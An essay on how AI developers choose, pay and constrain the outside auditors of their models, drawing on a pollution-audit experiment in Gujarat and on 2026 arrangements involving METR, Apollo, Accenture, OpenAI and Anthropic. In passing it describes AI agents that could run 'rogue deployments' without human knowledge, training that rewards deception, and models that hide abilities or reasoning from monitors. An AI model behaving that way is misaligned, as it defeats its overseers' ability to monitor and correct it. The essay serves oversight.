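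Auditors may find it hard to avoid hiring people who own shares in AI developers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some of the people with the skills to assess AI models come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time. An auditor that refuses to hire them loses expertise, but one that does may have staff who gain financially if the developer does well. An evaluator who hopes to work at the developer in two years also has a reason to be agreeable now, and may have nothing on paper to disclose.

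A developer can also influence an audit through the choice of question. METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research and stated that its summary did not cover the model's alignment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That question is reasonable, but it matters who chose it, because someone who hears only that METR evaluated Opus 5.5 could easily assume that METR also checked whether the model behaves as intended.

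### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such arrangements change what auditors report comes from a two-year randomised experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and filed a report with the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Auditors did have to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Plants under this system reported paying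 an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and inferred that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system as a control group. For the other 233, they picked the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which were not allowed to audit these plants, made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

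To find out how truthful audits were under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges take readings at a sample of control plants near the end of the second year, without telling the auditors that this might happen. For suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, the auditors reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

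Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that were their customers. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than in the control group. Most of this reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's practice of punishing extreme violations most severely. It threatened closure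 or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over. The size of the average effect also depends on several extremely dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

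The experiment was too small to test each reform separately, so it can't show what random assignment or central payment would achieve without the others. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every reformed plant's auditor became eligible for it at once. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at control plants, presumably because they realised that someone might recheck those too. The researchers think the reforms depend on each other. Without rechecks, auditors could keep the higher fee and change nothing. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers.

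### How far Gujarat applies to AI

The finding that the same firms reported differently under different terms probably carries over best to AI auditing, so a developer can't settle doubts about its auditor by pointing to the auditor's good character. The finding is also mildly encouraging for evaluators who work inside a developer. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests, but in Gujarat better incentives overcame most of the bias. Those auditors, though, spent about a day at a plant per visit, while an embedded evaluator may share an office with the developer's staff for months.

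Rechecking is harder in AI. The colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. A second AI team can rerun a sample of tests or rescore the transcripts, but it has no instrument for measuring whether the risk of catastrophe is "low". An accuracy bonus is therefore risky too, since auditors paid for agreeing with a second team may learn to guess its answers.

There are also far fewer AI audits. In Gujarat, where colleges rechecked 20% of readings, an auditor who invented ten readings had an 89% chance of having at least one remeasured. If an AI auditor completes three audits a year and someone re-examines a random 20% of all audits, the chance that at least one of the three is re-examined is 49%. For AI, somebody would need to re-examine part of nearly every audit.

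Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and assigning a new one to a plant was cheap. An AI auditor, however, needs weeks or months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors face such start-up costs, assignments of more than a year may work better. They also note that an auditor with few competitors has more reputation to lose, but that in the United States this has not kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

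Finally, the Gujarat regulator could close a plant, but most AI audits have no such authority behind them. The regulator also approved the experiment's interventions and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. A researcher who wanted to assign auditors to AI companies at random would need each company's consent or a law.

### Auditors with something else to sell

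In the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen saw signs of fraud but ignored them because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the other services that American auditors may sell to the companies they audit and set up a body to oversee auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't require it.

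One case in AI looks similar, though nobody has accused the firm of hiding anything. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly.

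Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found that a Claude model was unsafe, Accenture's consultants might have to explain to their clients why they had recommended it. So even if Accenture did the evaluation for free, it would have a commercial reason to want Claude to do well.

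More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on the day of the announcement, calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions. Developers should not own or govern an evaluator, and the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with them and accept no payment or reward that depends on what it finds. These conditions would let a developer pay its evaluator a flat fee. But Accenture seems unlikely to meet the condition about other business unless "significant" is read very loosely. An accountant with the same ties to an audit client would have trouble meeting the American independence rule.

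Accenture has enough other clients to survive losing Anthropic, whereas a small nonprofit with one main customer might not. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI, which specialist evaluators may lack. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will evaluate other developers as well. That makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but doesn't necessarily make it neutral towards those developers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture has a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI, so it would have much the same conflict when evaluating OpenAI.

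Anthropic concedes that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and says it is paying now because the work is urgent. Urgency is a reasonable defence of the payment, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator also had to be a business partner. At a minimum, Accenture should keep Faculty's evaluators out of the joint business group, pay them no bonus tied to the group's sales, and state publicly that it has done both.

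Smaller firms can have the same problem. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that companies that rank language models using private test questions have a conflict of interest when their clients include the developers they rank. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it makes it harder for outsiders to notice a biased ranking.

### METR's dependence on goodwill

METR is much stricter about payment. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It evaluated Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and it took no money from OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Its income comes from donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to the CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In all of 2024 it received $13.6 million.

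An auditor that refuses fees can still face questions about money. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Free credits for using a developer's models can also save an auditor a lot of money, because long tests of AI agents are expensive to run. These credits are much less worrying than a consulting contract, but an auditor should still disclose their value and whether the developer could withdraw them.

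METR could continue without any one company's money, but it also needs access to unreleased models, which only developers can grant. About a year after METR's early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found no sign that METR had received special access since.

METR has been unusually open about how its reliance on companies affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without the companies' knowledge or permission. METR wrote that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgment calls. Participants could leave silently at any point before approving the use of their confidential information. METR set a relatively high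 bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It nonetheless stands by its claims and conclusions.

Even if all of this is true, it gives some cause for worry. All of the choices METR describes favoured the companies, and although most careful authors would cut a claim that is both weak and beside the point, a reader can't judge the combined effect of dozens of such choices. The silent exit matters most, because a company that disliked where the assessment was going could have left without the public knowing it had taken part, so readers can't tell whether the four participants who stayed to the end were the only ones who started.

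Still, METR's disclosure makes the report more trustworthy. Other evaluators presumably face similar pressures and say less about them. The companies also had no right to approve the final report, which METR calls an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

METR's relationship with Anthropic has since become closer. Six METR employees, more than a tenth of its full-time staff of under 50, now have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and access to many internal systems. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets and may shield the team from colleagues who want to keep Anthropic happy. But it also means that fewer people at METR can check the team's reasoning, and both groups still answer to the same organisation.

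### Who else could choose and pay

The companies hiring auditors this month don't have to wait for a new law to make them harder to replace. A developer could sign a contract for several years, give up the right to cancel it because of a finding, and let the independent board committee appoint the auditor. It could also promise to announce any change of auditor and let the departing auditor explain any disagreement in public. American listed companies already have to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the departing one. These steps would give auditors some security, but the developer would still choose them.

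**Licensed verification organisations** are private auditors that a government licenses to check whether developers meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire them. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five such organisations, and California has passed two laws on the subject. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still select and pay the organisation that certifies them. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes this licensing model, argues that government oversight would keep auditors from "rubber-stamping" to win favour with the big developers.

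Gujarat certified its auditors and could revoke their certification, but they still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. Limiting auditors to three years with the same plant didn't prevent this either, so we should expect less from rotation too. The threat of losing a licence works only if somebody regularly checks auditors' work. A licensing law that funds those checks would be much stronger than one that only sets entry requirements.

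**Assignment by a public body.** An agency could keep a list of qualified auditors and draw one at random for each developer, so that a reputation for leniency would no longer win an auditor work. A short list would weaken this. If only five organisations can assess a frontier model and three of them do business with its developer, the draw is between the other two, and the developer will know both well. An agency might also assign a team that lacks the right skills, or face lobbying over who gets onto the list. In Gujarat the researchers ran the draw themselves, so their results don't show how well an agency would resist such pressure.

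**Pooled funds.** Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They estimate this at $10–50 million per company. Even $10 million could pay for several AAL-2 audits. An independent nonprofit would administer the fund, and assessors would rotate after a set period.

The money would still come from the companies. If contributions are voluntary, they can threaten to stop paying when the fund chooses an auditor they dislike. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to provide the initial funding. A fund also can't make a company give access to the auditor the fund picks. The researchers in Gujarat financed the central pool with money they had raised for the study, so the experiment is not evidence about a pool that polluters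 pay for. Duflo and colleagues knew of no existing market in which someone other than the audited company hires the auditor. A compulsory levy, with a board on which developers have no majority, would meet most of these objections, but it would need legislation.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, which would make developers insure themselves against the harm their systems cause. Insurers should want accurate assessments because they have to pay claims if they underestimate the risk, whereas an auditor that wrongly approves a model may lose some reputation. Insurers could hire their own auditors or charge less to developers that pass a credible assessment.

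The incentive is weakest for the worst disasters. If a policy covers up to $1 billion and an accident does $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss and has little reason to care about the rest. Insurers also learn slowly from rare disasters. If a developer has a 2% chance of a major accident each year, there is an 82% chance of ten years without one, and throughout that time an insurer that charged too little would appear to have priced the risk correctly. Koivula and Tlaie also see a role for insurance but warn that AI risks can be systemic and global, unlike most car accidents. They add that the incentive depends on liability laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm. Insurance looks more promising for frequent, moderate harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's data, than for catastrophes.

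**Government auditors.** A public body like Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't need a developer's fee and has no consulting business to protect. Public funding doesn't give it access, however, as the missing test of Mythos 5.1 shows. A government that buys a company's models, or wants its national companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, may also not welcome bad news about them. Public agencies struggle to match AI companies' pay. Government inspections can also fall short. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors in 1996 because the state's inspections seemed to be failing to enforce the pollution limits.

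## Agreeing access, scope and the right to publish

The developer controls the model, the logs and access to the building, no matter who appoints the auditor. Before testing starts, the auditor and developer therefore have to agree on what the auditor may see, which questions it may pursue and what it may publish. They have no standard contract to copy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for appropriate access but doesn't define what is appropriate. OpenAI said in November that there are no standards yet for evaluations by outsiders embedded in a company, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

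### What each kind of access can settle

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines terms for different kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model queries and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its internal activity as it runs, and can train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. Time matters too, since an auditor with three days to study the weights may learn less than one with a month to send ordinary queries.

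| Access | What the auditor can do | Claims it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Test the product much as a customer or attacker would | The safeguards resist known attacks |
| A version without safeguards | Measure ability without refusals in the way | The model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Raw reasoning | Read the working that a model writes before it answers | The model did not cheat or plan to deceive; a monitor would notice if it did |
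| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen tasks | An attacker could not retrain it to be dangerous; it is not hiding an ability |
| Model internals | Look inside the model for signs of suspicion or concealment | It behaves well for reasons other than noticing the test |
| Training records and earlier versions | See which tasks the model practised and what earned a reward | Training did not encourage bad behavior |
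| Documents and logs | Compare written policy with what happened | Staff followed the procedure; no incident occurred in internal use |
| Staff interviews | Ask how the work is really done | The documents give a fair picture |

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, presumably without its usual safeguards. It also provided updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and the model's raw reasoning. With these, METR (2026) could measure what the model was able to do, but could not have checked what its training had rewarded.

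An auditor can also review the developer's experiment instead of running its own. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it tested whether a malicious actor could train the model past the company's danger thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. METR described the scope as intentionally narrow, and OpenAI's guidelines defined which recommendations were in scope. Such a review can expose weaknesses in an experiment, but it can't show how far a more skilled attacker would get.

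When a developer publishes a model's weights, an auditor can assess the model without negotiating with the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's assessments and marks three of them, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, as having had no company involvement. Anyone can fine-tune such a model and examine its internals, but an outside auditor still has no right to see the training records or question the people who built it.

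Auditors often find out from interviews what else to ask for, and it matters a lot who chooses the interviewees. Suppose five people on a team of 100 know that a monitor was switched off for a week. An auditor who interviews ten people picked at random has a 42% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the ten, it can leave out all five. If any employee is free to approach the auditor, the auditor can learn about the monitor as long as one of the five comes forward.

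### Protecting both sides' secrets

Developers worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to their rivals. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, developers have discussed having their own employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But an employee is less likely to admit a problem to an auditor while a colleague looks on, and exclusive assignments would leave some developers without an experienced evaluator because so few people are qualified.

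The worry about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, according to its list of updates. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) explained in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that for a pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

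Auditors have secrets as well, such as private test questions that a developer could train its next model on, even by accident. A secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents the machine's owner can't read, can protect both sides. The developer loads the model and the auditor loads the questions, both in encrypted form. The chip then issues a signed record of exactly which program is running. Both sides check this record, and only the agreed results leave the enclave.

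This works best for a fixed test with a simple score, and even then it leaves gaps. The signed record identifies the program and the model file inside the enclave, but someone still has to show that the file is the model that customers or staff use. If the enclave releases only scores, the auditor can't read the transcripts, where testers usually discover that a model cheated or a tool broke. If it also releases the transcripts, it may expose the raw reasoning that the developer wanted to protect. An enclave also doesn't help with interviews or board minutes.

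When the auditor gives the developer the full report, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the text the same day. This is a short code that would be different if even one character of the text were changed, and it reveals nothing about the contents. If a regulator or court later obtains the unredacted report, it can use the code to check that neither side has rewritten it.

### What the companies agreed to

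METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public details could appear in the public report. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said the depth of access had let it put a bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

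In October, Anthropic set out three tiers of access. Its terms for METR appear in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length.

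| | Frontier Risk Report pilot | Anthropic's top tier (METR) | OpenAI's four agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Most capable internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information on use and monitoring | Office space, company hardware and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Varies by assessor: selected models, earlier versions, training data, monitoring records |
| Off limits | Whatever a company chose not to share | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack; for Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
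| Choice of staff | The staff each company had working on the exercise | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo and Transluce deal with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Redaction | Any non-public information; METR noted it only where it judged the loss highly relevant | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may say publicly whether a cut was justified | Confidential information; Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |
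| Veto | None over the public report; companies saw a draft a week before | None | None over Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo needs confirmation before it can publish what staff tell it |
| Exit | A company could leave silently until it approved the use of its information | Both sides announced the arrangement, so an early end would be hard to hide | The same, and Apollo has promised two reports |

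Anthropic's lower tiers are more restrictive. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish, according to NDTV. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic itself lists freedom to publish among four conditions for evaluating frontier models, and SecureBio doesn't yet have it. The company told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. New evaluators may well misread something, but Anthropic could correct their mistakes through a right to comment, without needing a right to approve.

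The ban on sharing architectural details matters even at the top tier, because an auditor asked whether monitors can follow a model's thinking needs to know whether the design lets the model do much of its thinking without writing it down. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the issue warrants it. METR can say publicly when it disagrees with a redaction of its report. Readers would benefit equally from knowing when Anthropic had turned down a request for architectural details.

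OpenAI's agreements are narrower and differ considerably. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards), and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this covers less than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publicly disclose its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with about eight weeks of work in early 2027. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work, and it does resemble the kind of help that would make Goodfire a poor judge of the same training later.

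Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors has access to the company's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That may be true, but employees don't have to ask before talking to colleagues, so the terms don't match Altman's promise.

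thezvi raises a more basic objection, which is that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Deeper access to a training run would not fix that. It is also close to what the White House accord asks of an outside auditor, who is to assess whether a company's controls operate as intended. The METR and Apollo projects do cover some controls, including monitoring, but a reader should not take four assessors at work in the building as a sign that somebody is examining the whole company.

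### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is specific enough to compare the claims Apollo has to check with the access it will have. Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

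To check the first claim, Apollo has to see the tasks a model practised and what earned a reward. OpenAI has agreed to provide code, data and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and the available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can largely test the second claim by querying the models. The third claim is about past events, so Apollo needs logs of what OpenAI's agents did, and any gaps in those logs weaken the claim. To check the fourth, Apollo needs both the raw reasoning and the monitors meant to read it.

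In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating one part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. He said that assessors have access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

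Chen and Meinke could both be right. The largest reinforcement learning run provides an enormous amount of evidence, but it is only part of what shapes a model's behaviour. If Apollo finds a task in that run that rewarded deception, the first claim is false regardless of the rest of the training, which matters a great deal only if Apollo finds nothing. Suppose a model practised on 1,000 kinds of task, one of which rewarded deception, and the auditor can examine 200 chosen at random. There is an 80% chance that the auditor will miss the bad one.

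Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. That would be disappointing but still useful, provided Apollo says which claim it couldn't settle and what it would have needed to settle it. Apollo's terms allow this, since each of its reports must list the questions it couldn't assess.

The rule on interviews is less reassuring. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is fair in one respect, because employees can be wrong or repeat gossip. But if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor missed a week of activity and OpenAI declines to confirm it, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something about monitoring.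 That could mean a serious failure or a misunderstanding.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's reports.

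Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to evaluators already known to it that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

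Neither reply flatly contradicts the sources. Anthropic's does not rule out discussions that fit the description, and the company confirmed that it keeps approval rights over new evaluators. OpenAI's denial concerns the full text, but removing even one paragraph can change what a reader takes from a report. OpenAI's terms had also not always allowed evaluators to disclose redactions. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed from it, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

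Earlier terms were even stricter about approval before publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the 2025 gpt-oss review also needed OpenAI's approval. METR disclosed this at the top of each. The autumn agreements are clearly better in this respect, and no law required the companies to make them.

Redaction is still the harder problem, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for access, whether or not anybody says so. The two sides could agree on a third person, bound by confidentiality, to read the disputed passage and publish a one-line ruling on whether it matters to the conclusion. None of the 2026 agreements described here includes such a referee.

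### METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration

On 5 November, three weeks after METR's six staff moved into Anthropic, METR published an assessment of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The assessment still gives a good idea of what an auditor can learn from deep access and how much a reader can then check.

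Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR interviewed Anthropic employees and analysed internal data that the company supplied, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

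METR could not have established this from public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October, and that including the recent internal ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He adds that someone looking only at public models could plausibly have argued that the new Mythos class was a one-off jump and the underlying rate had not changed.

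Explaining the acceleration was harder. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and judged that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gathered those figures through interviews and informal Slack polls, so they are people's impressions. Even if they are accurate, research as a whole may not go 12 times faster. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go only about 1.8 times faster.

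METR also reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. That may be the most important finding for anyone worried about AI systems that improve themselves, but readers can check very little of it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR wrote that some of the findings that "most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted". NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and that METR's own team had some disagreements.

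"We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote, and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a strong argument for keeping the details from the public, but a weaker one for keeping them from a second auditor or a government agency, either of which could have checked the analysis without publishing it.

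It is unclear whether Anthropic would have wanted the assessment to find faster or slower progress. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress may attract investors as much as it alarms regulators. If Anthropic's data are complete, the assessment supports a fairly firm conclusion that the company's scores rose faster, and a more tentative one that AI was the main reason. The assessment is not evidence about other developers, and bottlenecks could still appear even though none were visible in October.

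### Employees who talk to auditors

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, who had been the technical point of contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, without specifying what he had said or done. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to third-party safety organisations, and denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Both statements appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

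OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. It says that all three violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to the most detailed account, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times titled *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI was investigating a leak about its model designs. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing Signal messages with an outside researcher.

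Balesni said the investigators named that researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom METR had contracted to help with the Hugging Face logs. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Wang says the stated reason in her case was repeated access to an executive's email, access she had earlier asked the company to remove.

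Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. Balesni feared that the company would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR. METR was still among the four assessors in November, though with a narrower scope than it wanted.

The dismissals may affect audits even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Employees who don't know which conversations are allowed can stay safe by saying nothing. Auditors then lose the people most likely to tell them a document is misleading, and their reports won't show the loss because nobody can list the conversations that didn't take place.

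Korbak wants developers to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. The rules could name the approved channels, list the few subjects that are off limits, and promise that nobody will be penalized for an honest answer given through those channels. They would also protect the company, which could point to the rule an employee had broken. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would give an employee with bad news about a manager reason to hesitate.

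### How silent exit distorts the record

Companies could leave METR's pilot silently, so a company missing from the Frontier Risk Report, such as xAI, might have declined to take part, left partway through or never been invited. If companies are more likely to leave when the findings are bad, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is.

Suppose auditors carry out 100 assessments on these terms and find a serious problem in 30. Half of the companies with a serious problem leave before publication, and a tenth of the others leave for unrelated reasons. The public then sees 78 reports, and 15 of them (19%) describe a serious problem, although auditors found serious problems in 30% of assessments. If nine in ten of the companies with a serious problem left, the published figure would fall below 5%.

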